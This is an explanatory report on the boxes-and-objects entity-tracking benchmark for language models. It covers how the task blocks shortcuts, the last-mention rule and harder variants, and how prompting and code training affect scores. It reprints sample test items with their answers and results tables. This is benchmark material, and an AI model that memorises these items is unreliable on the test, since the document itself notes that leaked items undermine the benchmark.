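# The boxes-and-objects test of entity tracking, and whether training on code improves it

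## What the boxes task asks of a language model

The boxes task tests language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting how a given text continues. The model receives a few plain English sentences listing what seven boxes contain, followed by a series of changes in which objects are removed from a box, added to one, or moved between boxes. It then has to complete a sentence about what one box holds at the end. Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* to measure entity tracking. In their first experiments, only models trained on large amounts of computer code did well, even though the test contains no code.

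Entity tracking means working out the current state of the things a text describes after the text has reported changes to them. Kim and Schuster explain it with a recipe that tells the cook to put eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl and mix them into a light batter, then make sure the final batter doesn't have any lumps of flour or sugar. To follow this, a reader has to notice that "a bowl" introduces a new object but "any lumps" does not, because there should be none. The reader also has to recognize that "a light batter" and "the final batter" are the same batter, which linguists call resolving coreference. Entity tracking is separate from both of these and consists of knowing that the eggs are now in the bowl and, after the mixing, that they have become part of a batter.

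Much of this information never appears in the text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the example of someone taking a key out of a box that held only a key. Readers infer at once that the box is empty.

The boxes task tests entity tracking with few of the other demands of understanding a text. The boxes are numbered, and in the standard version each object keeps one name throughout, so the model has hardly any coreference to resolve. A harder variant brings back some ambiguity. The task also doesn't require knowledge of how substances such as batter behave.

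### One item worked through

An appendix to Kim and Schuster's paper contains an item about Box 6. Box 0 starts with the painting, Box 1 with the bell and Box 2 with the guitar. Box 3 has the egg, the mirror and the sheet, Box 4 has the chemical, and Box 5 has the disk and the wire. Box 6 has the glass and the knife. Five sentences then describe changes to the boxes' contents, and the item ends with an unfinished sentence about Box 6.

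| Sentence in the text | Box 6 afterwards | Operations on Box 6 so far |
|---|---|---|
| (opening description) | glass, knife | 0 |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4. | knife | 1 |
| Put the gift into Box 5. | knife | 1 |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. | knife, guitar | 2 |
| Put the milk into Box 4. | knife, guitar | 2 |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. | knife, guitar | 2 |

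The right answer is the guitar and the knife.

Each of the five sentences is one operation. A "put" adds a new object to a box, and a "remove" takes an object out. A "move" changes two boxes because, as Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, it is a removal from one box chained to an addition to another. Operations are counted separately for each box. Box 6 has an operation count of two because only the two moves change its contents. The sentences about the gift, the milk and the mirror make the text longer but don't affect Box 6.

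Shortcuts give the wrong answer on this item. Copying the opening description gives the glass and the knife. Listing everything the text mentions alongside Box 6 gives three objects, one too many. Using only the last relevant sentence gives just the guitar. A model has to combine the opening description with both moves to get the correct pair.

The same text yields much easier questions. Nothing happens to Box 0, so its operation count is zero and copying "the painting" from the opening is enough. Such a question requires only binding, the link between an object and its box before any change. Box 2 has a count of one and ends up empty, but as with the key, the text never states this. Box 4 has a count of two, like Box 6, but both of its operations add something, so the shortcut of listing everything mentioned with the box gives the right answer, which is the chemical, the glass and the milk.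 Two questions with the same operation count can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty.

Questions about boxes with a count of at least one are the non-trivial cases, and accuracy on them is the figure that matters in any result on this task. Copying a box's original contents sometimes gives the right answer even on these questions, by luck. For example, if the knife had moved from Box 6 to Box 2 and back, Box 6 would have a count of two but still hold its original contents.

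Kim and Schuster used a program to generate their texts from 100 nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, with at most three objects per box. They chose the objects and operations so that no single word would reveal an answer. They asked about each of the seven boxes before the first operation and after each of the twelve operations in a full scenario, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and nothing else, though order and a missing "the" do not matter. A model that answered "the knife" for Box 6 would get no partial credit.

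### Training, prompting and code

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The boxes task therefore ends with an unfinished sentence instead of a question. Tang and colleagues, for instance, end the text with "Box 1 contains the", so that the next token has to begin the name of an object.

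The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Developers set most of them during pretraining: they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and the time at weeks or months. The product is a base model. It continues text, and nobody has yet trained it to answer questions or obey instructions. (T5, a smaller model that Kim and Schuster also used, learned by restoring damaged passages of text instead of continuing them.)

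There are two ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular task. One is to put solved examples, called in-context demonstrations, in the prompt, the text that the model receives. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made this method prominent. "Zero-shot" means no demonstrations and "2-shot" means two. In Kim and Schuster's 2-shot prompt, the first demonstration has no operations, so its answer repeats the opening description. The second has six operations on the same boxes and gives the new contents of all seven.

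A demonstration might teach a model the task on the spot, or it might only show which of the things the model learned in pretraining the prompt calls for. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined their terms to leave this open. Kim and Schuster used demonstrations in good part because they lead a model to answer in a form that a program can mark.

The other way is fine-tuning, which does change the weights. Researchers train the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues. They also warn that a fine-tuned model can pick up accidental regularities in those examples, so that its score overstates its ability. If a model passes the boxes task with two demonstrations, pretraining must already have supplied most of what the task takes. Passing only after training on tens of thousands of solved box problems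 shows that the model could learn the task, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it learned anything that carries over to other texts.

Alignment tuning is further training that makes a model follow instructions or hold a conversation. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, use the term for several methods, including training on example answers and on human preferences. In a well-known case, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers collected people's comparisons of model outputs and used those preferences as a reward signal to fine-tune GPT-3. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training. Alignment tuning matters for the boxes task because a model can fail by misinterpreting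 the prompt, and because developers often release models that have had both code training and alignment tuning, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

The phrase "trained on code" covers rather different kinds of models. Some were built to write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced one of these, Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT models on Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Here, "additional code training" means training an existing model further on a large body of source code, as OpenAI did. Others are general models with some code in the ordinary pretraining mix, a practice Kim and colleagues already described as increasingly customary in 2024.

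A language model trained on "some code" may have seen a lot of it. Olmo 3 is a model family whose training data is all public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the main pretraining mix as 76.1% web pages and 6.89% code from GitHub. The mix totals 5.93 trillion tokens, so the code amounts to 409 billion, including repeats from a pool of 137 billion. Code Llama, one of the specialised models in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, got about 500 billion tokens of additional training. A recent general model may therefore have seen nearly as much code as an older code model received on top of its starting model, so labels such as "text model" and "code model" are not very informative without token counts.

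In all of these cases the test is in English, and the model doesn't have to run or write a program. The claim about code is therefore a claim about transfer, that practice with one kind of text improves performance on another. Kim and Schuster speculate that code helps because writing it correctly requires keeping track of the values of variables. Suppose a program creates a list containing "glass" and "knife", deletes the first item and appends "guitar". Whoever writes the next line has to know what the list now contains, which is more or less the Box 6 problem. Ordinary prose also reports changes, but a model can usually predict most of a novel's next words fairly well while tracking only roughly where things are.

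### The two questions

High accuracy on the boxes task does not by itself show that a model tracks states, because different internal procedures can produce the same outputs. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that the task also requires other abilities, such as putting the meaning of a sentence together from its parts, and say they could not rule out that one of these explains the differences between models. Tang and colleagues examined the internal workings of several models and concluded that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the text reveals which box is in question, rather than updating a record of the boxes after each sentence.

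Whether that counts as tracking depends on the definition. This report defines tracking as working out the current state after reported changes. That definition does not prescribe a method, so a person who rereads the whole text after hearing the question also meets it. A better question about a model's method is whether it still gives right answers when the wording, the objects and the order of events change.

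Failure on the boxes task is also hard to interpret. Drożdż and Heilbron object that the texts are so formulaic that the task is closer to solving a puzzle or executing a program than to understanding a story. They report that much smaller models than those Kim and Schuster had singled out do well when the changes are described in short narratives. If they are right, some models that fail the boxes task can still track entities well in stories.

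The other question is whether code in the training data causes the success. Comparing models pretrained from scratch, with the share of code as the only difference, would answer it. The models in the 2023 study were far from matched in this way, and OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained them. Kim and colleagues came closer a year later by comparing released models with versions of the same models that had undergone additional code training. But the second model in each pair had also had more training overall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training.

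If the boxes texts resemble programs, training on code might raise scores by making the format familiar, with little effect on how well a model tracks entities in a recipe or a story. A gain on the boxes task would then be a real effect of code training but weak evidence that code improves entity tracking in general.

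## How the task blocks shortcuts, and which shortcuts remain

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task after re-examining an earlier result that had looked like good evidence of entity tracking. That result came from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which studied two language models, T5 and BART, using a dataset called Alchemy. An Alchemy text lists the colored liquid in each of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix it. After "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" and "Mix", a reader must work out how much liquid the first beaker now holds and what color it is.

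Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict the next instruction, then froze its weights. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given fact off a model's internal activations, to identify what was in the beakers rather than asking the model. The probe used the activations at the words that first describe a beaker. Those activations can reflect later instructions because both models read the whole text before they produce anything. The probe got the final state right for 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5.

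The problem is that 62.7% of the states the researchers probed were the same as at the start, because one instruction changes at most two beakers and they probed all seven after every instruction. They had reported this number as the score of a baseline that assumes nothing ever changes. A probe on an untrained network with random weights scored 64.9%.

Kim and Schuster identified a second group of easy cases, beakers that started with liquid and ended empty. These made up 24.9% of all final states (32.4% were empty in total). An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to determine the final state, whatever the beaker held before. Unchanged and emptied beakers together make up 87.6% of the data, which leaves 12.4% that tests tracking. The probe's accuracy was 86.8% on the easy cases and 3.1% on the rest.

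This breakdown is severe, but it doesn't show that the models can't track entities. Some of the remaining cases require adding up units of liquid or knowing that red and green make brown, and a model could fail at either while following the pouring correctly. Kim and Schuster say only that the result is inconclusive.

They found similar problems in two other experiments from the same paper. One used TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The probe had to judge statements about the game world after a player's moves, such as whether a door was locked, and it scored 96.9% for T5. But many of the statements have the same answer in every game (the chest drawer is always in the bedroom), and always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5% without any knowledge of what the player did. The probe made only about a quarter as many errors as that baseline, so the result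 is still some evidence of entity tracking, but much weaker evidence than 96.9% suggests.

In the other experiment, Li and colleagues took T5's activations for a beaker from a text that says to drain it, and pasted them into the activations for a text that says to drain a different beaker. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. Kim and Schuster object that the pasted beaker was always a drained one, so the experiment mainly shows that the word "drain" affects the activations for the earlier description. Showing that those activations encode the beaker's state would require operations that don't reveal their own outcome.

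### Four design principles

Kim and Schuster drew four requirements from this for any test of entity tracking. The table lists each requirement, the shortcut it should block, and how they addressed it.

| Requirement | Shortcut it blocks | What the boxes task does |
|---|---|---|
| The states should not follow patterns that are common in pretraining text | Guessing from general knowledge, for instance that eggs end up in a bowl | Moves unrelated objects between numbered boxes |
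| No single word or phrase should predict a state without the earlier text, taken in order | Seeing "drain" and answering "empty" | Has no operation that simply empties a box |
| Demonstrations and training examples should share few words with the test | Associating particular words with particular answers | Changes the names and phrasings in the AltForms version |
| Filling slots in a remembered template should not work | Learning which positions in a text hold the answer | Keeps the layouts of opening descriptions apart between training and test |

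The standard version doesn't meet all of these requirements. Its demonstrations use the same sentence patterns as its test questions, so the requirement about shared words is met only in AltForms and in a fine-tuning test with new object names. The requirement about order is even harder to meet.

Naturally occurring texts such as recipes can't guarantee any of these properties, so Kim and Schuster wrote a generator. They define a world as W = (O, n, m, e), where O is the set of objects, n is the number of boxes, m is the most objects a box can hold, and e is the expected number of objects per box at the start. They set n = 7, m = 3 and e = 2, and O contains the 100 nouns.

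The program draws a random opening state and then twelve operations, each from those possible at that point, so it never moves a knife out of a box that has no knife in it. Fixed templates turn the state and the operations into English. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 of these scenarios and set aside 990 for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing. Each scenario has 91 questions, so the test set has 90,090. To save money, for several comparisons they used subsamples of about 5,000 questions, chosen so that each operation count still appeared.

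To block slot-filling, the task assigns each opening description a "signature", which lists how many objects each box holds. The Box 6 item has the signature 1113122, because Box 0 has one object, Box 3 has three, and so on. No opening in the training data matches one in the test data once the object names are ignored. A model that memorized a training answer as "the third noun and the eleventh noun" (the positions of the guitar and the knife in the Box 6 opening) would therefore not find that layout in the test data. This check covers only the openings. The operation sentences follow the same three patterns throughout, so a model could still learn to handle those patterns without learning anything more general.

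### AltForms, MoveContents and AmbiRef

AltForms is meant to detect a model that has learned only the patterns. The test question stays in the standard wording, while the demonstrations or training examples describe the same kinds of events in other words. Where the test has "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3", a demonstration would have "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C". An instruction to remove an object becomes "Take the furby out of Container A". The objects are also different, and many have unusual names, such as "biscotti" and "spork".

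According to Kim and Schuster, the two sets share no words except "the" and "into". However, the demonstrations in their appendix prompt include "machine" and "bill", which also appear in the standard demonstrations. A model seems unlikely to learn the task from these two nouns.

MoveContents and AmbiRef change the test so that the meaning of a sentence depends on what came before it. MoveContents adds an operation that moves everything in a box without naming the contents. In Kim and Schuster's example, Box 2 starts with the tea, Box 0 starts with the fan, the gift and the letter, and Box 6 starts empty. One instruction is "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", and a later one moves the letter from Box 0 to Box 6. Box 6 ends up with the tea and the letter, but no sentence places the tea there by name.

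In AmbiRef, the objects have adjectives, and an operation drops the adjective when the box holds only one object of that type. In the example, Box 0 holds a red guitar and Box 2 holds a blue one. "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6" must mean the blue guitar, but a reader can only tell this by knowing what Box 2 holds. The answer has to include the adjective. The models Kim and Schuster tested did worse on both of these versions than on the standard one.

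### Scoring and the random baseline

Requiring the exact contents of a box is a strict standard. If a model placed each object correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get a box with three objects right at most 73% of the time (0.9³). Partial credit would give this model a much higher score, but it would also reward a model that just copies the opening description, since some of the original objects are often still in the box.

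Strict scoring also counts mistakes unrelated to tracking. Kim and colleagues noticed that smaller models often strayed from the requested format or left out boxes, so they restricted the output to a fixed pattern. Tang and colleagues end their prompts with "contains the", which "nothing" can hardly follow, so they excluded empty boxes from most of their experiments. Because of differences like these, scores from different studies of the boxes task are not directly comparable, even when the scenarios come from the same kind of generator.

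Researchers report accuracy separately for each operation count because an average over all questions mixes two abilities, copying a box's initial contents and tracking changes to them. Kim and colleagues report that Llama 7B scored 97.9% on boxes with no operations but 4.3% on boxes with at least one, because it was copying. Its average over all questions was 28.7%, which might suggest weak and unreliable tracking. The average would also depend heavily on how many untouched boxes the test included. There are always plenty of these early in a scenario, since one operation affects at most two of the seven boxes.

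Even when results are split by operation count, a model that copies a box's initial contents can be right by luck if the box returns to those contents. In their first experiment, Kim and Schuster therefore also separated the boxes whose final contents matched their initial contents from those whose contents differed. A model that copies does well on the first group and fails on the second.

The random baseline, a floor for these percentages, names zero to three objects drawn from those that appear in the same clause as the queried box. For Box 6, the candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar. Kim and Schuster don't say how the baseline decides how many objects to name. If all four sizes are equally likely, the chance of naming two objects is 1/4, and the chance that those two are the guitar and the knife is 1/3, since three objects form three pairs. The chance of naming exactly the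 guitar and the knife is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or about 8%.

A guesser that chose from all 13 objects in the text would do far worse. Those objects form 78 pairs, so its chance of being right would be 1/4 × 1/78, or 1 in 312. This is why Kim and Schuster call their baseline strong. The baseline's chance varies between boxes in the same text. Box 4 also has three candidates, but all belong in the answer, so under the same assumption the baseline gets it right one time in four.

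A model that beats this baseline does more than list objects mentioned near the box's name. But it doesn't necessarily follow events in order, because a simple rule that ignores nearly all of the order answers every question in the standard version correctly.

### The last-mention rule

The rule is to find the last sentence that mentions each object and use it to determine where the object is. If that sentence describes the object being put or moved into a box, the object is in that box. If it describes the object being removed, the object is no longer in any box. If only the opening description mentions the object, it hasn't moved. This analysis is the report's own and is based on the wording of the test items, not on an experiment.

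Applied to the Box 6 item, the rule gives this:

| Object | Last sentence that mentions it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| knife | opening description | Box 6 |
| guitar | Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. | Box 6 |
| glass | Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4. | Box 4 |
| milk | Put the milk into Box 4. | Box 4 |
| gift | Put the gift into Box 5. | Box 5 |
| mirror, sheet | Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. | no box |
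| painting, bell, egg, chemical, disk, wire | opening description | their original boxes |

Box 6 holds the knife and the guitar, which is correct, and the rule has placed everything else correctly as well.

The rule works because every operation in the standard version names the objects it affects. An object's last mention therefore shows where it ended up, and what the box held in between is irrelevant. In this item, no object appears in more than one operation, so the five operation sentences could come in any order without changing the answer.

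Kim and Schuster write that the task becomes intrinsically harder with more operations on a box, because a model has to combine the opening description sequentially with each of them. This is true for a reader who updates a list of contents after every sentence. Under the last-mention rule, though, an object that has moved six times is no harder to place than one that has moved once, as long as the reader can find its most recent mention. More operations on a box do usually mean more candidate objects to check and more outdated mentions to ignore, which could also explain why accuracy falls as the number of operations rises. Falling accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model is simulating the boxes step by step and making mistakes along the way.

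The standard version is still not trivial. To apply the rule, a model has to distinguish the box an object leaves from the box it enters, recognize that a removed object is in no box, and give later sentences priority over earlier ones. It also has to do this for every candidate and then name exactly the right set. Under the definition used here, a model that does this has tracked the entities, but the standard version can't show whether it keeps a running record of the world. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in every operation may even make models less likely to keep one.

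The rule depends on the generator leaving out certain cases. For example, it would fail if two boxes could each hold a pill and the text removed only one of the pills. Tang and colleagues list this among several removal cases absent from the original dataset.

### Where the rule fails

The rule fails on MoveContents. In the tea example, the tea is last mentioned in the opening description, which places it in Box 2, so the rule gives only the letter as the contents of Box 6. To include the tea, a model has to track what was in Box 2 when its contents moved.

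Such moves can also form chains. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, illustrate this with two boxes. Box A has an apple and Box B is empty. The contents of A go to B, someone puts a book into A, and then the contents of B go back to A. The last-mention rule gives the right answer for Box A, the apple and the book, only because the apple has returned to where it started. If the text ended one sentence earlier, the rule would be wrong, because it would still place the apple in A.

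Fagnou and colleagues turn texts like this into a diagram, with an arrow from each state to every later state that directly depends on it. They define depth as the length of the longest path along the arrows. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes text in layers, and its attention layers let one position in the text draw on information from others. They prove that if each attention layer can only link directly connected states, the model needs at least ⌈log₂(depth + 1)⌉ attention layers. The bound is logarithmic because each layer can double the number of steps linked together. After one layer joins steps into pairs, the next can join those pairs.

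They tested the formula on an abstract puzzle in which numbers point to earlier numbers in chains up to 15 links long. For this puzzle, the formula gives four layers. One-layer transformers reached 49.9% accuracy and two-layer ones reached 77.6%. Reaching 100% took four to five layers.

By the same formula, a chain of twelve "move the contents" operations would require four layers. Large models have many more than that, so the limit can't explain why one would fail on MoveContents. But four layers is only the minimum the architecture needs, and ordinary training may not lead a model to use its layers this way. The standard version has no chain to follow, because each object's place depends on a single sentence.

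MoveContents also allows a shortcut that Kim and Schuster tried to avoid. They left out an operation that empties a box because it would let a model ignore everything before it, as "drain" does in Alchemy. But "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" also empties Box 2, so if nothing has entered Box 2 since, that sentence alone is enough to answer a question about it. Questions about the box that receives the contents are hard, while questions about the box that loses them are easy, and an average over both would hide this difference.

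A later sentence can also shorten the chain. The generator only produces possible operations, so "Move the tea from Box 6 to Box 3" shows that the tea is now in Box 3, even if a model had failed to track it until then. A model therefore only has to follow the moves made since an object was last named.

AmbiRef breaks the rule differently, by making it unclear which sentences mention which object. Suppose the blue guitar is in Box 2 and another guitar is in a different box. After "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6", a rule that matches the word "guitar" would move both guitars to Box 6. A rule that matches only the full name, "the blue guitar", would leave that guitar in Box 2. To answer correctly, a model has to identify which guitar was in Box 2 at that point. In the published example, the opening description is enough for this, because the contents of Box 2 haven't changed yet. The test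 is stronger when a guitar has already changed boxes.

The wording of the standard version also allows a cruder shortcut. The opening uses sentences like "Box 1 contains the apple", and the questions end with "Box 1 contains", so a model can answer by copying what followed that phrase earlier. This repetition makes the right answer easy for boxes with no operations but biases the model toward the wrong one when the contents have changed, so the standard wording may understate how well some models track changes. Tang and colleagues rewrote the opening as "The apple is in Box 1" to prevent this copying.

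### Keeping the test out of training data

All of these safeguards depend on the model not having seen the test. But a published test can end up, answers included, in the web text that developers use for pretraining. According to an unofficial copy of the instructions that came with the data, Kim and Schuster released the test as a password-protected archive to prevent this. Web crawlers can't normally read the contents of such a file.

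A password on one copy of the test data does not protect test items that appear elsewhere. An upload called *Box Dataset* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the splits from the 2023 paper under names that include the generator's settings ("exp2_max3" for two expected objects and a maximum of three). Visitors must log in and share their contact details to open the files, which also keeps out simple crawlers. The paper prints complete prompts and several solved items in plain text, and anyone who tests a commercial model sends the questions to the company that runs it.

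Leakage of the test data into training probably doesn't explain the first results, because Kim and Schuster ran their GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 experiments in January 2023, months before the paper appeared. Leakage is a more serious possibility for models trained later. For those models, new scenarios protect the test better than a password on the data does, and researchers can easily generate them with different objects and wordings.

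## Which models succeed when prompted, and what demonstrations add

In January 2023, Kim and Schuster gave the boxes task to four models. Flan-T5 base and Flan-T5 XL, with 250 million and 3 billion weights, are versions of T5 that Google trained further on about 1,600 tasks with instructions. GPT-3 davinci is an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights, trained mainly on text. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 text-davinci-003 on both text and code, then tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its size, but Kim and Schuster thought it was probably close to davinci's.

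Each prompt consisted of a short instruction, two demonstrations and a new scenario. The OpenAI models had to continue from "Box 0 contains" and list the contents of all seven boxes. Flan-T5 often stopped after the first box, so Kim and Schuster asked it about one box at a time.

Only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as more operations affected a box, but after seven operations it still predicted the exact contents more than 25% of the time.

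The Flan-T5 models' accuracy stayed high on boxes that ended up with their original contents and near zero on the rest, which shows that the models were copying the opening description. They did worse than the random baseline on changed boxes because copying the original contents always gives a wrong answer there, while random guesses are sometimes right.

Davinci also mostly repeated the opening description, but less reliably. Copying that description gives the right answer for boxes that have returned to their original contents, but Davinci's accuracy on these boxes dropped steeply as the number of operations increased. This means the operations affected its answers, but not in a useful way.

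The Flan-T5 prompt may have encouraged copying a box's initial contents. One of its demonstrations is about a box that nothing happens to and the other is about a box that gains a map, so both answers include everything the box held at the start. Neither shows a box losing an object, and the prompt gives no wording for an empty box. But this can't be the main reason for the copying, because davinci mostly copied too, even though its demonstrations included removed objects and an empty box.

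Flan-T5's failure is weak evidence about training on text in general, because even the XL version is much smaller than davinci. Davinci's failure is stronger evidence, but davinci's training differs from text-davinci-003's in human feedback as well as code. Kim and Schuster then compared six OpenAI models to separate the two effects, as the next section describes.

### The harder versions, and GPT-4

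Kim and Schuster ran only text-davinci-003 on the harder versions at first, because no other model had passed the standard one. On MoveContents and AmbiRef, it beat the random baseline when few operations affected a box, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of such operations rose.

These versions matter because the last-mention rule fails on them. However, they still contain many operations that name their objects in full, and the published accuracy curves pool all the questions, so some of the correct answers at low counts must come from questions the rule can handle. The results are consistent with a model that sometimes infers which objects an unnamed set contains, but they are weaker evidence for this than the gap above the baseline suggests.

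Kim and Schuster report results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, in an appendix. It did considerably better than text-davinci-003 on all three versions, although its accuracy also declined with more operations. OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's training data, training procedure or architecture, so Kim and Schuster declined to draw any conclusion about why it was better, and the results can't show whether training on code helps.

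### What the demonstrations did for text-davinci-003

AltForms tests whether text-davinci-003 learned the task from the demonstrations, for instance by picking up a pattern such as "leave out whatever comes after the word Remove". Its demonstrations describe the same events as the standard ones in different words. For example, in the standard prompt someone removes the car from Box 0 and later puts the plane there, while in AltForms someone takes the biscotti out of Container A and later places a tetrapod inside it. Each container starts with as many objects as the corresponding box, and the operations match one to one, in the same order, so any change in accuracy should come from the wording.

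The accuracy of text-davinci-003 dropped slightly for boxes with more than two operations. These demonstrations couldn't have taught the model how "Remove", "Put" or "Move" operations change a box's contents, because they don't use any of those words to introduce an operation. The model must have learned this before it was prompted, which is why Kim and Schuster concluded that the demonstrations weren't teaching the task.

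The model could still have learned from the AltForms demonstrations what kind of answer to give. Their answers follow the layout the test requires ("Container A contains the tetrapod, Container B contains the icicle" and so on), and they show that the model should report where the objects end up.

Kim and Schuster also tested text-davinci-003 with a zero-shot prompt, which had no demonstrations and described the format in words, using the letters A to G for the contents of the seven boxes. Accuracy fell only slightly, and some of the drop may be due to the format, since the template doesn't show what to write when a box is empty or holds several things. Demonstrations made the model a little better at a task it could already do. But OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, and a base model might depend on demonstrations much more.

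Kim and Schuster also found that the OpenAI models did worse when asked to describe one box than when asked to describe all seven. There are at least two possible reasons. A demonstration that lists all the boxes gives the model seven solved answers instead of one. Describing the boxes in order may also help, because by the time a model reaches Box 6, it has already written its predicted locations for many of the objects and can rule those objects out. The comparison changes both things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

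### Llama and CodeLlama with different prompts

Tang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison of prompts on two base models from Meta. Llama-3.1-70B is a general model with 70 billion weights, and CodeLlama-13B is a smaller model trained further on code. The "completion" prompt contains only the scenario and the start of the answer. The "instruction" prompt explains the task and tells the model to write "Box X contains nothing" for an empty box. The 2-shot prompts add to that instruction two demonstrations that show the contents of either one box or all seven. The first table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.1-70B.

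| Operations on the box | Completion | Instruction | 2-shot, one box | 2-shot, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 42.0 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 65.5 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 43.1 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 37.9 | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 |

The table for CodeLlama-13B has an extra column, for plain completion with empty boxes left out.

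| Operations on the box | Completion | Completion, no empty boxes | Instruction | 2-shot, one box | 2-shot, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

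Llama's score depends heavily on the prompt, and a test that used only plain completion would make it look barely able to track entities. With one operation, its score rises from 28.8% on plain completion to 91.5% with two demonstrations of all the boxes. With seven operations, it rises from 26.4% to 55.3%.

Llama's completion scores are also much higher with two operations than with one, and higher with four than with three. Tracking two changes can't be easier than tracking one, so the empty boxes probably explain the pattern.

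A prompt that ends in "contains the" rules out "nothing" as an answer, so even a model that has tracked the box's contents correctly must name an object when the box is empty. Even when the prompt ends in "contains", little in it leads a base model to continue with "nothing", because every box in this dataset starts with something inside and the scenario never says that a box is empty. Tang and colleagues attribute a large share of CodeLlama's errors to empty boxes.

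Boxes are more often empty after an odd number of operations. About three quarters of the boxes in this dataset should start with one object, given how the generator draws the numbers. If each operation adds or removes one object, such a box holds zero or two objects after one operation and one or three after two, so it can be empty only after an odd number of operations. Some operations affect several objects and some boxes start with more than one, which weakens the pattern but doesn't eliminate it.

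The two completion columns for CodeLlama give a rough estimate of the share of boxes that were empty. If the model got every empty box wrong, the share of non-empty boxes equals its score on all boxes divided by its score on non-empty ones. For one operation this is 5.1/12.6, or about 40%, so about 60% were empty. The next table compares these estimates with Llama's gain from plain completion to the 2-shot prompt with all boxes.

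| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of empty boxes (%) | 60 | 19 | 48 | 28 | 39 | 26 | 42 |
| Llama's gain (percentage points) | 62.7 | 22.3 | 47.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 28.9 |

The two rows are very similar except at seven operations. Much of Llama's apparent improvement in tracking may just come from starting to say "nothing" when a box is empty. By this estimate, only about 40% of the boxes held anything after one operation, so Llama's 28.8% on plain completion means it was already right about roughly seven in ten of those boxes.

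This is only an estimate. If the run without empty boxes also used the prompt ending in "the", that hint would have raised CodeLlama's score and made empty boxes look more common than they were. The figure for seven operations is uncertain because it comes from dividing one very small percentage by another. Similar totals also don't prove that the gains came from the empty boxes. Separate scores for empty and non-empty boxes would show whether they did.

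Llama's scores with the instruction support the same explanation and show that demonstrations do more than supply the word "nothing". Adding the instruction raised Llama's accuracy at every odd number of operations and lowered it at every even number, for example from 56.3% to 42.0% at two operations. This pattern would be expected if Llama had started answering "nothing" too often. With demonstrations of one box added, its accuracy at two operations was 73.7%. The demonstrations apparently helped Llama identify when a box is empty, which is part of tracking and not just of formatting.

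CodeLlama benefits much less from demonstrations. Compared with the instruction alone, demonstrations of one box lowered its accuracy from 31.6% to 16.1% at one operation and from 32.7% to 12.3% at two. As in the Flan-T5 prompt, neither of these demonstrations shows an empty box or a box losing anything. Even the 31.6% with the instruction alone is low, because always answering "nothing" would score about 60% at one operation if the estimate above is right.

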